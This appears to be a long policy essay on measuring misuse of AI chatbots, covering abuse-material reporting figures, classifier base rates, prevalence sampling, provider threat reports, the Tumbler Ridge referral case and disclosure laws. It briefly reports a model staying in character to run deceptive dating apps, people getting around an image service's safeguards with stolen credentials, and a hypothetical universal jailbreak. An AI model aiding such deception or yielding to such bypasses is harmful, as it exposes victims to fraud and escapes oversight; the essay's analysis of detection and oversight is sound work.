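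Anthropic could measure the error rate directly by having reviewers decide a random sample of bans again, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the first decision. A few thousand cases would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.4% from one of 10%.

### Reports of child abuse material

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to pass such reports to the police. OpenAI's figures have risen steeply. The earliest come from a letter it sent to US senators, and the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page.

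| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports OpenAI filed rose 79-fold, but the amount of content reported rose only 23-fold. OpenAI probably began filing separate reports for items it would once have grouped together. Using report counts alone to measure the growth in content would overstate it more than threefold.

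OpenAI says it may report the same user or image several times, so its count of content can exceed the number of different images or offenders. It also says that its number of reports includes supplements with further information about the worst cases. Across all the companies that report to NCMEC, only 48% of the images submitted in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

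A 23-fold increase is still large, and the explanations are much the same as for Anthropic's bans. ChatGPT gained many users over that year. In March 2025 OpenAI gave it a new image generator, which quickly became popular and created more opportunities for abuse and more uploads to scan. The company's 2024 letter describes scanning what people upload to its image tools, while the 2025 report covers material or child endangerment found anywhere on its platforms. To tell which changes mattered most, it would help to know the number of unique users, how each case was detected, and whether the person uploaded an image, generated one or only wrote text.

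The law can also change what companies report. In 2024 the REPORT Act required them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in addition to the abuse images they already reported. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new law and regards the higher number as closer to the true scale of the crime. This is unusually clear evidence that a change in reporting raised a count.

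Anthropic provides more detail on how it finds this material. Until mid-2025 it described only hash-matching, and it then added classifiers for new images. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. Its figure for early 2026, 15,079, counts reports instead of pieces of content, so it isn't strictly comparable.

Hash-matching, rather than the classifiers, accounts for most of the increase in reports in early 2026. Anthropic attributes 12,614 reports to hash-matching, 2,018 to the classifier for new images, and 193 to grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These add up to 254 fewer than the total. Hash-matching alone produced two and a half times as many reports as the items Anthropic reported by all methods in the previous half-year. More users, more uploads, a larger database of known images or wider scanning could each explain this growth.

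OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and, unlike Claude, generates images, so the ratio doesn't measure how attractive each service is to offenders.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's reports show that a large count can mean something very different from what people assume. In July 2025 The New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related child abuse material in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000.

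None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation that The Star carried in January 2026, found that Amazon had used hash-matching to scan public web data before training its models on it, and had reported the apparent matches. The reports concerned this data, not misuse of AI by Amazon's customers.

The confusion came partly from NCMEC's reporting form. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for reasons such as finding a known image in training data, catching someone uploading one to a chatbot, or detecting a newly generated image. Without further detail, these reports look alike. She blames NCMEC for the form and for not correcting the public's impression sooner, and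 Amazon for not explaining what it was sending.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports didn't include the image itself or even its digital fingerprint. Fallon McNulty, who runs the reporting system, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable" because her staff couldn't find out where the material came from or get it removed. Amazon replied that it didn't have those details because of how it had gathered the data.

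Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) said in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it had filed 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025 and that human reviewers had since found 99.60% of them to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. It also supplied web addresses for the confirmed material where it could, so NCMEC eventually received some usable information.

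These retractions changed the national figures. In March 2026 NCMEC gave the number of AI-related reports for 2025 as more than 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon. In its annual report, NCMEC now puts the number at more than 400,000. AI-related reports rose about 22-fold over the year by the first total and about sixfold by the second.

The remaining reports are still a mixture. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page puts them into rough groups:

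- Over 145,000 involved people using AI on an abuse file without a text prompt.
- Over 133,000 had some connection with AI, but NCMEC couldn't tell what it was.
- Over 30,000 involved attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt.
- Over 12,000 concerned material in training data.
- Over 7,000 involved people generating or possessing AI-made abuse material.
- Over 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

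Pfefferkorn had welcomed the news about Amazon in January as a sign that reports of AI-generated abuse material were rare. That interpretation fits the 7,000 but may be too reassuring about the other groups, particularly the one whose nature nobody knows. Companies also label this material poorly. From 2023 to 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The label therefore greatly undercounted these files, although it produced a large overcount in another statistic.

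A better measure of reporting would be how many reports investigators could use. NCMEC lists companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to tell which police force should receive them. In 2025 the list included Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI, although NCMEC says that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved in early 2026. Still, Techdirt notes that police have arrested people for using xAI's Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after reports from X, the social network where Grok operates.

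### Why most flags can be wrong

Amazon's error rate sounds like the work of a terrible detector, but rarity alone can make most flags wrong, as with attacks among ordinary coding requests. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is abusive, and that a classifier detects 95% of abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, 100 are abusive and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

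95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged conversations to find one abusive one. The next table shows what happens when the classifier improves.

| Abuse detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
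| 95% | 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching every abusive conversation would hardly help, because nearly all the errors are harmless conversations flagged as abusive. Even if false positives fell a hundredfold, about half the flags would still be wrong.

Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.05% of them, a lower rate than the classifier's in the example. Yet 99.6% of its reports were still wrong, because confirmed abuse images made up at most about two in every million items. Amazon had also set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything. That is reasonable for filtering training data, where discarding a million harmless pictures does little harm, but it was a bad way to decide what to report to an organization that investigates crimes.

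A raw count of flags is therefore almost useless as a measure of abuse. In the example, the classifier flags about 1 conversation in 1,000, which is 100 times the true rate. This doesn't mean that 99% of Anthropic's bans are mistakes, because a provider can use many conversations, payment details and links between accounts before it bans someone, and each additional piece of evidence can remove false positives.

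A statistician could try to correct for this by subtracting the expected false positives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the exact figures from the example, the formula gives the right answer, 1 in 100,000. But if the provider believes its false-positive rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the estimate becomes about 1 in 8,700, more than ten times too high. If it believes the rate is 0.11%, the estimate is negative. For rare abuse, the correction needs a more precise false-positive rate than most providers are likely to have.

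### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

A provider can estimate how common abuse is by drawing conversations at random, whether or not a classifier flagged them, and having people label each one. The share they label abusive includes abuse that the detectors missed, and it doesn't rise just because the provider installs a better detector or bans more people.

The difficulty is the size of the sample. If the true rate is *p* and reviewers label *n* conversations, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of *p*, is about

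1.96 × √((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*))

To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%, the provider sets this equal to 0.2 and solves for *n*:

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p* ≈ 96 × 9,999 ≈ 960,000

The sample needs to contain about 96 abusive conversations, whatever the rate of abuse. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is abusive, reviewers would have to read 960,000 of them. At one minute each, that would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to read ten times as many. A sample of 10,000 conversations would be nearly worthless, because even at the higher rate it would contain one abusive conversation on average, and none 37% of the time.

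Stratified sampling reduces the work by dividing conversations into groups and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 are abusive. A classifier flags 100,000 conversations as suspicious, including 9,500 of the abusive ones. The rate of abuse in the suspicious group is therefore 9.5%, high enough that reviewers need to label only about 900 conversations from it to estimate that rate to within 20%.

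The provider also has to sample the other 99.9 million conversations, or it would again measure only what its classifier detects. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 of these at random. About 61% of the time, they would find no abuse. If they found none, the rule of three implies that the rest of the traffic could contain up to about 3,000 abusive conversations. The provider could then report an estimate of roughly 9,500 from the suspicious group and an upper limit for the rest, after labeling about 101,000 conversations instead of 960,000. If reviewers did find an abusive conversation in the second group, it would raise the estimate by about 1,000. Adding a middle group of mildly suspicious conversations would make such jumps less likely.

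Labeling errors can distort the estimated rate of abuse even when the sample is perfectly representative. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive and reviewers wrongly mark 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 as abusive, the estimate will be double the true rate. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation the first marks as abusive and some of those the first marks as harmless. Some abuse does not show in a single conversation, as with the dating apps whose deception took place outside the chat. To measure that kind of abuse, the provider would have to sample accounts and review each one's activity as a whole.

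Random sampling also means reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. A provider could have an AI model do most of the labeling and send only the uncertain cases to human reviewers, though it would then have to measure the model's errors. Some business customers don't allow their conversations to be stored, so those conversations can't be sampled. The provider should state what share of its traffic this excludes, especially since careful abusers have good reason to use services that don't store conversations.

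### Estimates from YouTube, OpenAI and Grok's critics

Since 2021, YouTube has published a prevalence estimate called the "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers label a sample of viewed videos, including ones YouTube's own systems didn't flag. For the last quarter of 2020, YouTube put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%. At that rate, a simple random sample of about 56,000 views, which a large company can easily afford to label, gives a margin of error of 20% of the rate.

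Counting views makes sense for YouTube because a harmful video does more damage when more people watch it. It suits chatbots less well because a single conversation that helps someone build a weapon may have only one reader and would barely change an average over all conversations. Providers would need separate estimates for each kind of abuse, and even a large sample might include no cases of the rarest and most dangerous kinds.

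Chatbot providers can publish estimates for rare and sensitive conversations, as OpenAI did in October 2025 for users in distress, though not for abuse. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of users is higher, even though its definition is narrower, because one message is enough for a person to count. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the numbers significantly. Outsiders couldn't check the estimates, but OpenAI gave a rate, a unit and a definition, which Anthropic's ban totals lack.

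Outsiders made their own estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted. At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone able to collect the posts could study them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times looked at about 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

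Those estimates are 65% and 41% of the images. With a sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the first figure by less than one percentage point. The gap must come mostly from differences in what each organization counted as sexualized, how it classified the images and whom it included. The campaign group counted images of men and children as well as women, while the newspaper called its estimate conservative.

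The figure for children depends on only about 100 images in the sample, which gives a margin of error of about 20%, or a range of very roughly 18,000 to 28,000 images. Judging age from a picture probably adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. Neither estimate shows how many people had agreed to the images or covers images that users made privately in Grok's own app.

Even by the lower estimate, sexualized images were a large part of what Grok was posting. That estimate didn't depend on how many accounts xAI had banned or how many reports it had filed. Outsiders can't make similar estimates for most other chatbots because the conversations are private. Only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, can sample them.

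## What do published cases of abuse show?

Providers publish threat reports, which are case studies of abuse they found and acted on. These reports describe what particular users did and sometimes reproduce what the model wrote for them, giving outsiders a view into some private conversations. Readers can learn far more from a good case study than from a count of bans, but the reports cover only abuse that the provider detected and chose to write about.

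### From a lead to a report

A lead may come from a classifier, another company or something investigators notice online. Investigators look for other accounts run by the same people, compare the accounts' output with what has appeared on the internet, and judge who is behind the activity. The provider bans the accounts and decides whether to publish the case.

The case OpenAI called "No Bell" in its February 2026 report went through most of these steps. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT account that was producing articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian that they said came from a manager. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said the aim was to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

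Investigators matched the account's output to Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in several African countries. Facebook listed Russia and Ukraine as the locations of the managers of a few of these pages. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from someone else. The longer articles ran on real African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

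OpenAI concluded that the account "likely originated in Russia" but did not name a person, company or agency. It banned the account, and Meta banned the pages. Readers can check the public evidence, such as the byline and the page histories, but they have to rely on OpenAI's description of the prompts.

Judging who controls an operation is harder than showing that it exists. The best evidence about who controlled the sham research center in Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", came from the operators' paperwork. They had used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI inferred that the Russian group was probably running the center and not just working for it, but again named no government agency.

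Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and credits its sources. But its website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. This supports OpenAI's claim that the institute was deceptive, but the claim that Russians ran it still depends mainly on OpenAI's account data.

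### How the companies' reports differ

When OpenAI publishes a case of abuse, it usually describes the actor, their behavior, what the model produced for them and the impact. It sometimes adds technical detail. In June 2025, for example, it published a table of the methods that fake job applicants had used to mass-produce résumés, with the methods sorted into categories based on a standard catalog of hacking techniques.

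Anthropic's 2026 report covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's and gives more detail on how its own safeguards performed. For example, it acknowledges that Claude stayed in character for the deceptive dating apps. OpenAI also reports embarrassing outputs, such as a fake New York bar association card that ChatGPT made for scammers posing as lawyers, but it doesn't explain which safeguard should have prevented them.

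Google's reports come from a team that was tracking hackers before chatbots existed. Its November 2025 report sorted AI use by stage of attack and named hacking groups and malware families. One program it described, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen model while running. Google's own chat logs would not have shown this abuse because the program did not use Google's Gemini.

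In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described how five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. A year later, Microsoft named several people in a lawsuit over a scheme that used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI image service. Defendants can contest a court filing, but people accused in a threat report usually have no comparable way to respond.

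The companies' reports use different formats and categories, so readers can't add their cases together or use them to tell which product criminals abuse most. The same group may also appear in two companies' reports under different names.

### What a case can establish

The best-supported finding in most reports is that a particular use took place. A detailed case also shows how the abuser combined AI with other tools and people. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", operators in Cambodia bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking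 staff, and helped write daily reports that estimated how much money each victim had left to take.

An account like this is useful to others besides the AI provider because it shows that an advertising platform, a messaging app or a bank could also have interrupted the scam.

The evidence about results is weaker. OpenAI says in its summary that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in its section on impact it says only that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. Targets don't necessarily pay, and staff reporting to a criminal boss have a reason to exaggerate.

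Influence operations leave more public traces. In a case called "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but the comparison suggests that audience size mattered much more than who or what wrote the text.

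OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, with higher ratings as an operation spreads across platforms and into the mainstream media. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before he joined OpenAI's investigations team.

| Operation | Probable origin | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Several countries, partly for hire | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
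| No Bell (February 2026) | Russia | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | Russia | High 3 | Wide spread on social media |
| Two campaigns about US technology (June 2026) | China | 1 | One platform, little engagement |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Russia | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | Iran | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

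The scale measures where a message spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. No Bell ranks above Fish Food because real news sites ran No Bell's articles, although its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers and Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million. The Iranian stories drew few comments or shares even after legitimate outlets published them.

The Dark Clark case has the strongest evidence of an effect. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The denial shows that officials thought the rumor was worth answering, but not how many people believed it.

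### Which cases get published

Companies don't publish the number of investigations they left out of their reports or explain in much detail why they chose the ones they included. Readers therefore can't estimate how common a type of abuse is from how often it appears in the reports. They also can't tell from published cases whether safeguards are improving, because a year with fewer published cases could mean that the safeguards worked better, that abusers hid better or that investigators were working on something else.

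A company's choice of which cases to publish can also reflect its interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two small Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills. OpenAI linked the other to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so this part of the report wasn't about abuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI devoted a whole report to the activity even though it gave it its lowest impact rating.

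OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because they show which messages Chinese operators are testing, and it acknowledges that the debate about data centers is legitimate. Both points are reasonable. But OpenAI depends on data centers, so it has an obvious reason to publicize foreign involvement in the opposition to them, and readers could easily overestimate the importance of that involvement.

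### Speed or new capability?

OpenAI has repeatedly concluded that abusers use AI to do familiar things faster and don't gain new capabilities from it. In October 2025, it said they were adding AI to their existing methods.

The published cases of influence operations and scams mostly involve methods that existed long before chatbots, such as fake experts, paid commenters and romance fraud. Even Dark Clark, the most complex front that OpenAI says it has disrupted in two and a half years, relied heavily on human staff for its research.

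But the way companies find cases favors the same conclusion. If a model refuses the requests that would help an attacker most, those left in the logs will tend to be for translation, editing and routine code. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection. Companies' wish to publish striking cases creates a bias in the opposite direction, so the overall bias is hard to judge. Investigators also rarely know what an abuser could have done without the model, which they would need to know to show that it provided a new capability.

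Later evidence makes the conclusion look too broad for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, though the group broke into only a few. Such a campaign was possible before, but it required skilled people to work for much longer.

The distinction between speed and capability becomes less clear when AI lets one person do in a week what once took a team several months. This saves a team time, but it also lets a person working alone do something that was previously out of reach. The rocket cell in Yemen may be an example, although outsiders don't know how far it would have got without Claude. Newer models are also much better at hacking, as the Firefox tests of Fable 5's underlying model showed, so conclusions from abuse of older models may already be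 out of date.

### Abuse that a provider can't see

No Bell used several companies' products. The user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to alter a picture that seemed to have come from Gemini. OpenAI could see the articles, Google could presumably see the image requests, and Meta could see the Facebook pages. Sharing information helps companies connect these parts. For example, OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was linked to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

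When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its developer has no logs to search. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described teams using locally run models, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen.

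ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI found out only because the user came back for help with the writing. The campaign seems to have achieved little. OpenAI found videos with single-digit views, but its search was probably incomplete, because the user said social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

A provider that has agreed not to store a customer's conversations can still run a classifier on them as they happen, but it has nothing to search if a lead arrives weeks later. The covert biology platform kept its content hidden this way.

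Finally, people return after a ban. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes its return a year later, when it was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI has also found that large scam centers very often respond to a ban by starting again with slightly different behavior. A provider that doesn't recognize them may mistake one group for several.

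Together, these gaps probably skew the published record toward careless abusers who stay on one hosted service. For example, one of the scam workers in Cambodia gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

### Tumbler Ridge

The case that has most changed how OpenAI deals with the police also involved a returning user. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in an attack connected with a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

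OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the shooter's account in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold at the time. The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing people it has banned, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

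The ban therefore did very little. It ended one set of conversations, which cut off OpenAI's best source of information about what the person was thinking. It didn't warn anyone who might have intervened, or even keep the person off ChatGPT. Losing an account at least costs a spammer money, but someone planning to kill people doesn't need the account to do it.

O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer them to police. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised Canada a direct contact for its police and better detection of banned users who return.

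The letter suggests that OpenAI began these changes some months before it was written, possibly before the attack. If so, the company could have rechecked earlier bans for violence under the new criteria and might have found this account again. The letter doesn't mention any such review.

British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's claim that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them.

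The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since leaders could have overruled the reviewers on the ground that the case fell below the threshold. The new criteria may be enough if the threshold was the problem, but if leaders rejected good advice, the company also needs to change who makes the decision. The conversations would help settle which happened, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) repeats an allegation that the shooter got tactical help from ChatGPT, which outsiders can't check without the conversations.

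It is also unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, although the province says it could have. Officers would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to do so. The long gap also shows a weakness in looking for "imminent" violence, because someone can reveal a serious intention long before they have a date in mind.

### The case for and against wider referral

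OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read flagged conversations in context and pass the most worrying ones to a smaller group for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). That is roughly one for every four million users, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier. These referrals are separate from the 28 emergency requests for data that governments sent to OpenAI in the first half of the year (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*).

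Some referrals may well have saved lives. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and police arrested him. Keeping that conversation private would be hard to defend.

If OpenAI set a much lower threshold for referring users to the police, the additional users would be those whose conversations looked less dangerous, so a larger share of them would be harmless. They would include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and people who were angry for an evening, and a visit from armed police could frighten or even endanger them. OpenAI's staff would also have to read more private conversations. People struggling with violent thoughts might stop discussing them, including with a chatbot that could have urged them to get help.

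A case in Brazil shows how seriously a referral can affect a user. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context they needed, because the replies could show whether the conversation was a plan, a story or an argument. The referral may still have been correct, since a child's life may have been at stake.

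The case also shows that OpenAI can't fully control where its information ends up. Reporting a threat to police who answer to independent courts is very different from reporting it to a government that treats dissent as violence.

Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Under California law, the duty now applies when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's new criteria are broader because they don't require the user to mention a target. But its reviewers usually have only the text to judge from, and don't know the user as a therapist knows a patient.

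Those reviewers were still right to stop requiring an explicit plan, since few people would write one. When a case falls short of a referral, OpenAI could do more than ban the account. For example, it could have a specialist review the case again after a few weeks and search harder for a second account. Neither step would lead to a police visit, but both would require OpenAI to keep and read more of that person's data.

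OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As support, it links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer, but it doesn't say how many of the 200 or more referrals led to an arrest or how many involved someone harmless.

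## What must providers disclose by law?

OpenAI voluntarily published its count of police referrals, and Anthropic its ban totals and draft severity scale. Laws in the EU and the United States require some disclosure, but few cover weaknesses that haven't yet hurt anyone.

One test of the law is whether a provider must tell anyone else when a researcher reports a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in its deployed model and nobody is known to have used it for harm. Another is whether the law produces figures that readers can use to compare providers.

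In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that handle other people's content, and the AI Act regulates AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of very large "frontier" models. An older US federal law covers child sexual abuse material. The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
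|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Online services in the EU, except small firms | Content moderation totals | The public, yearly, or twice a year for the largest services | The whole report | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
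| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Anonymized yearly totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
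| US child-safety law | Online providers | Apparent child abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement | NCMEC, as soon as reasonably possible | Yearly totals by company | $850,000, then $1 million, for the largest providers |

The EU fines are far larger than the American ones. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the first half of 2026, the EU's 3% of annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion, compared with California's $1 million. The two states fine only "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither state's law sets a fine if they don't.

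### What the DSA templates cover

The DSA applies to companies that carry, store or help users find other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. Their reports give totals for the content they restricted, the complaints they received and the accounts they suspended. For the 2025 reports, companies had to use European Commission templates with the same categories.

Chatbots fit these templates badly. When Claude answers a question, no other user has posted anything, so it is unclear how much of the exchange the DSA covers. Anthropic reported on only "some aspects" of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and noted that the format is "not always suitable" for such a service. Its data include web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. The templates have no fields for jailbreaks, attack success rates or the prevalence of abuse.

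OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers a wider range of services over the whole year: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalog of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The letter also explains some counting rules that could mislead anyone who opened only the data files:

- OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service.
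- If it removes an item and also closes the account, that counts as two actions.
- It lists user reports under the violation the user alleged, even if its reviewers found a different one or none.
- For a broad category, it gives the median of the subcategories' median response times, however many reports each subcategory received.

Under the last rule, a category's published median can be far from the typical wait. Suppose OpenAI handles 999 reports in one subcategory in an hour each, and the only report in another takes 99 hours. The published median for the category would be 50 hours, although all but one report took an hour.

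The DSA requires companies to give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. This is useful because Anthropic's ban totals come with no such figure. But the requirement covers only moderation within the DSA's scope, and a general error rate doesn't show how a classifier performs against people trying to evade it.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, ChatGPT's search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits, and OpenAI must give access to data. They note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search are only part of its audience. Stanciuc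 (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November as the deadline to comply, though the DSA normally allows four months, which would run to the end of December.

The DSA wouldn't require OpenAI to report our hypothetical jailbreak when the company learned of it. OpenAI's risk assessment might discuss jailbreaks, but the public would see it only months later, possibly with redactions.

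Under the DSA, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. If it does, some referrals like those OpenAI now makes under its own policy would be compulsory in the EU.

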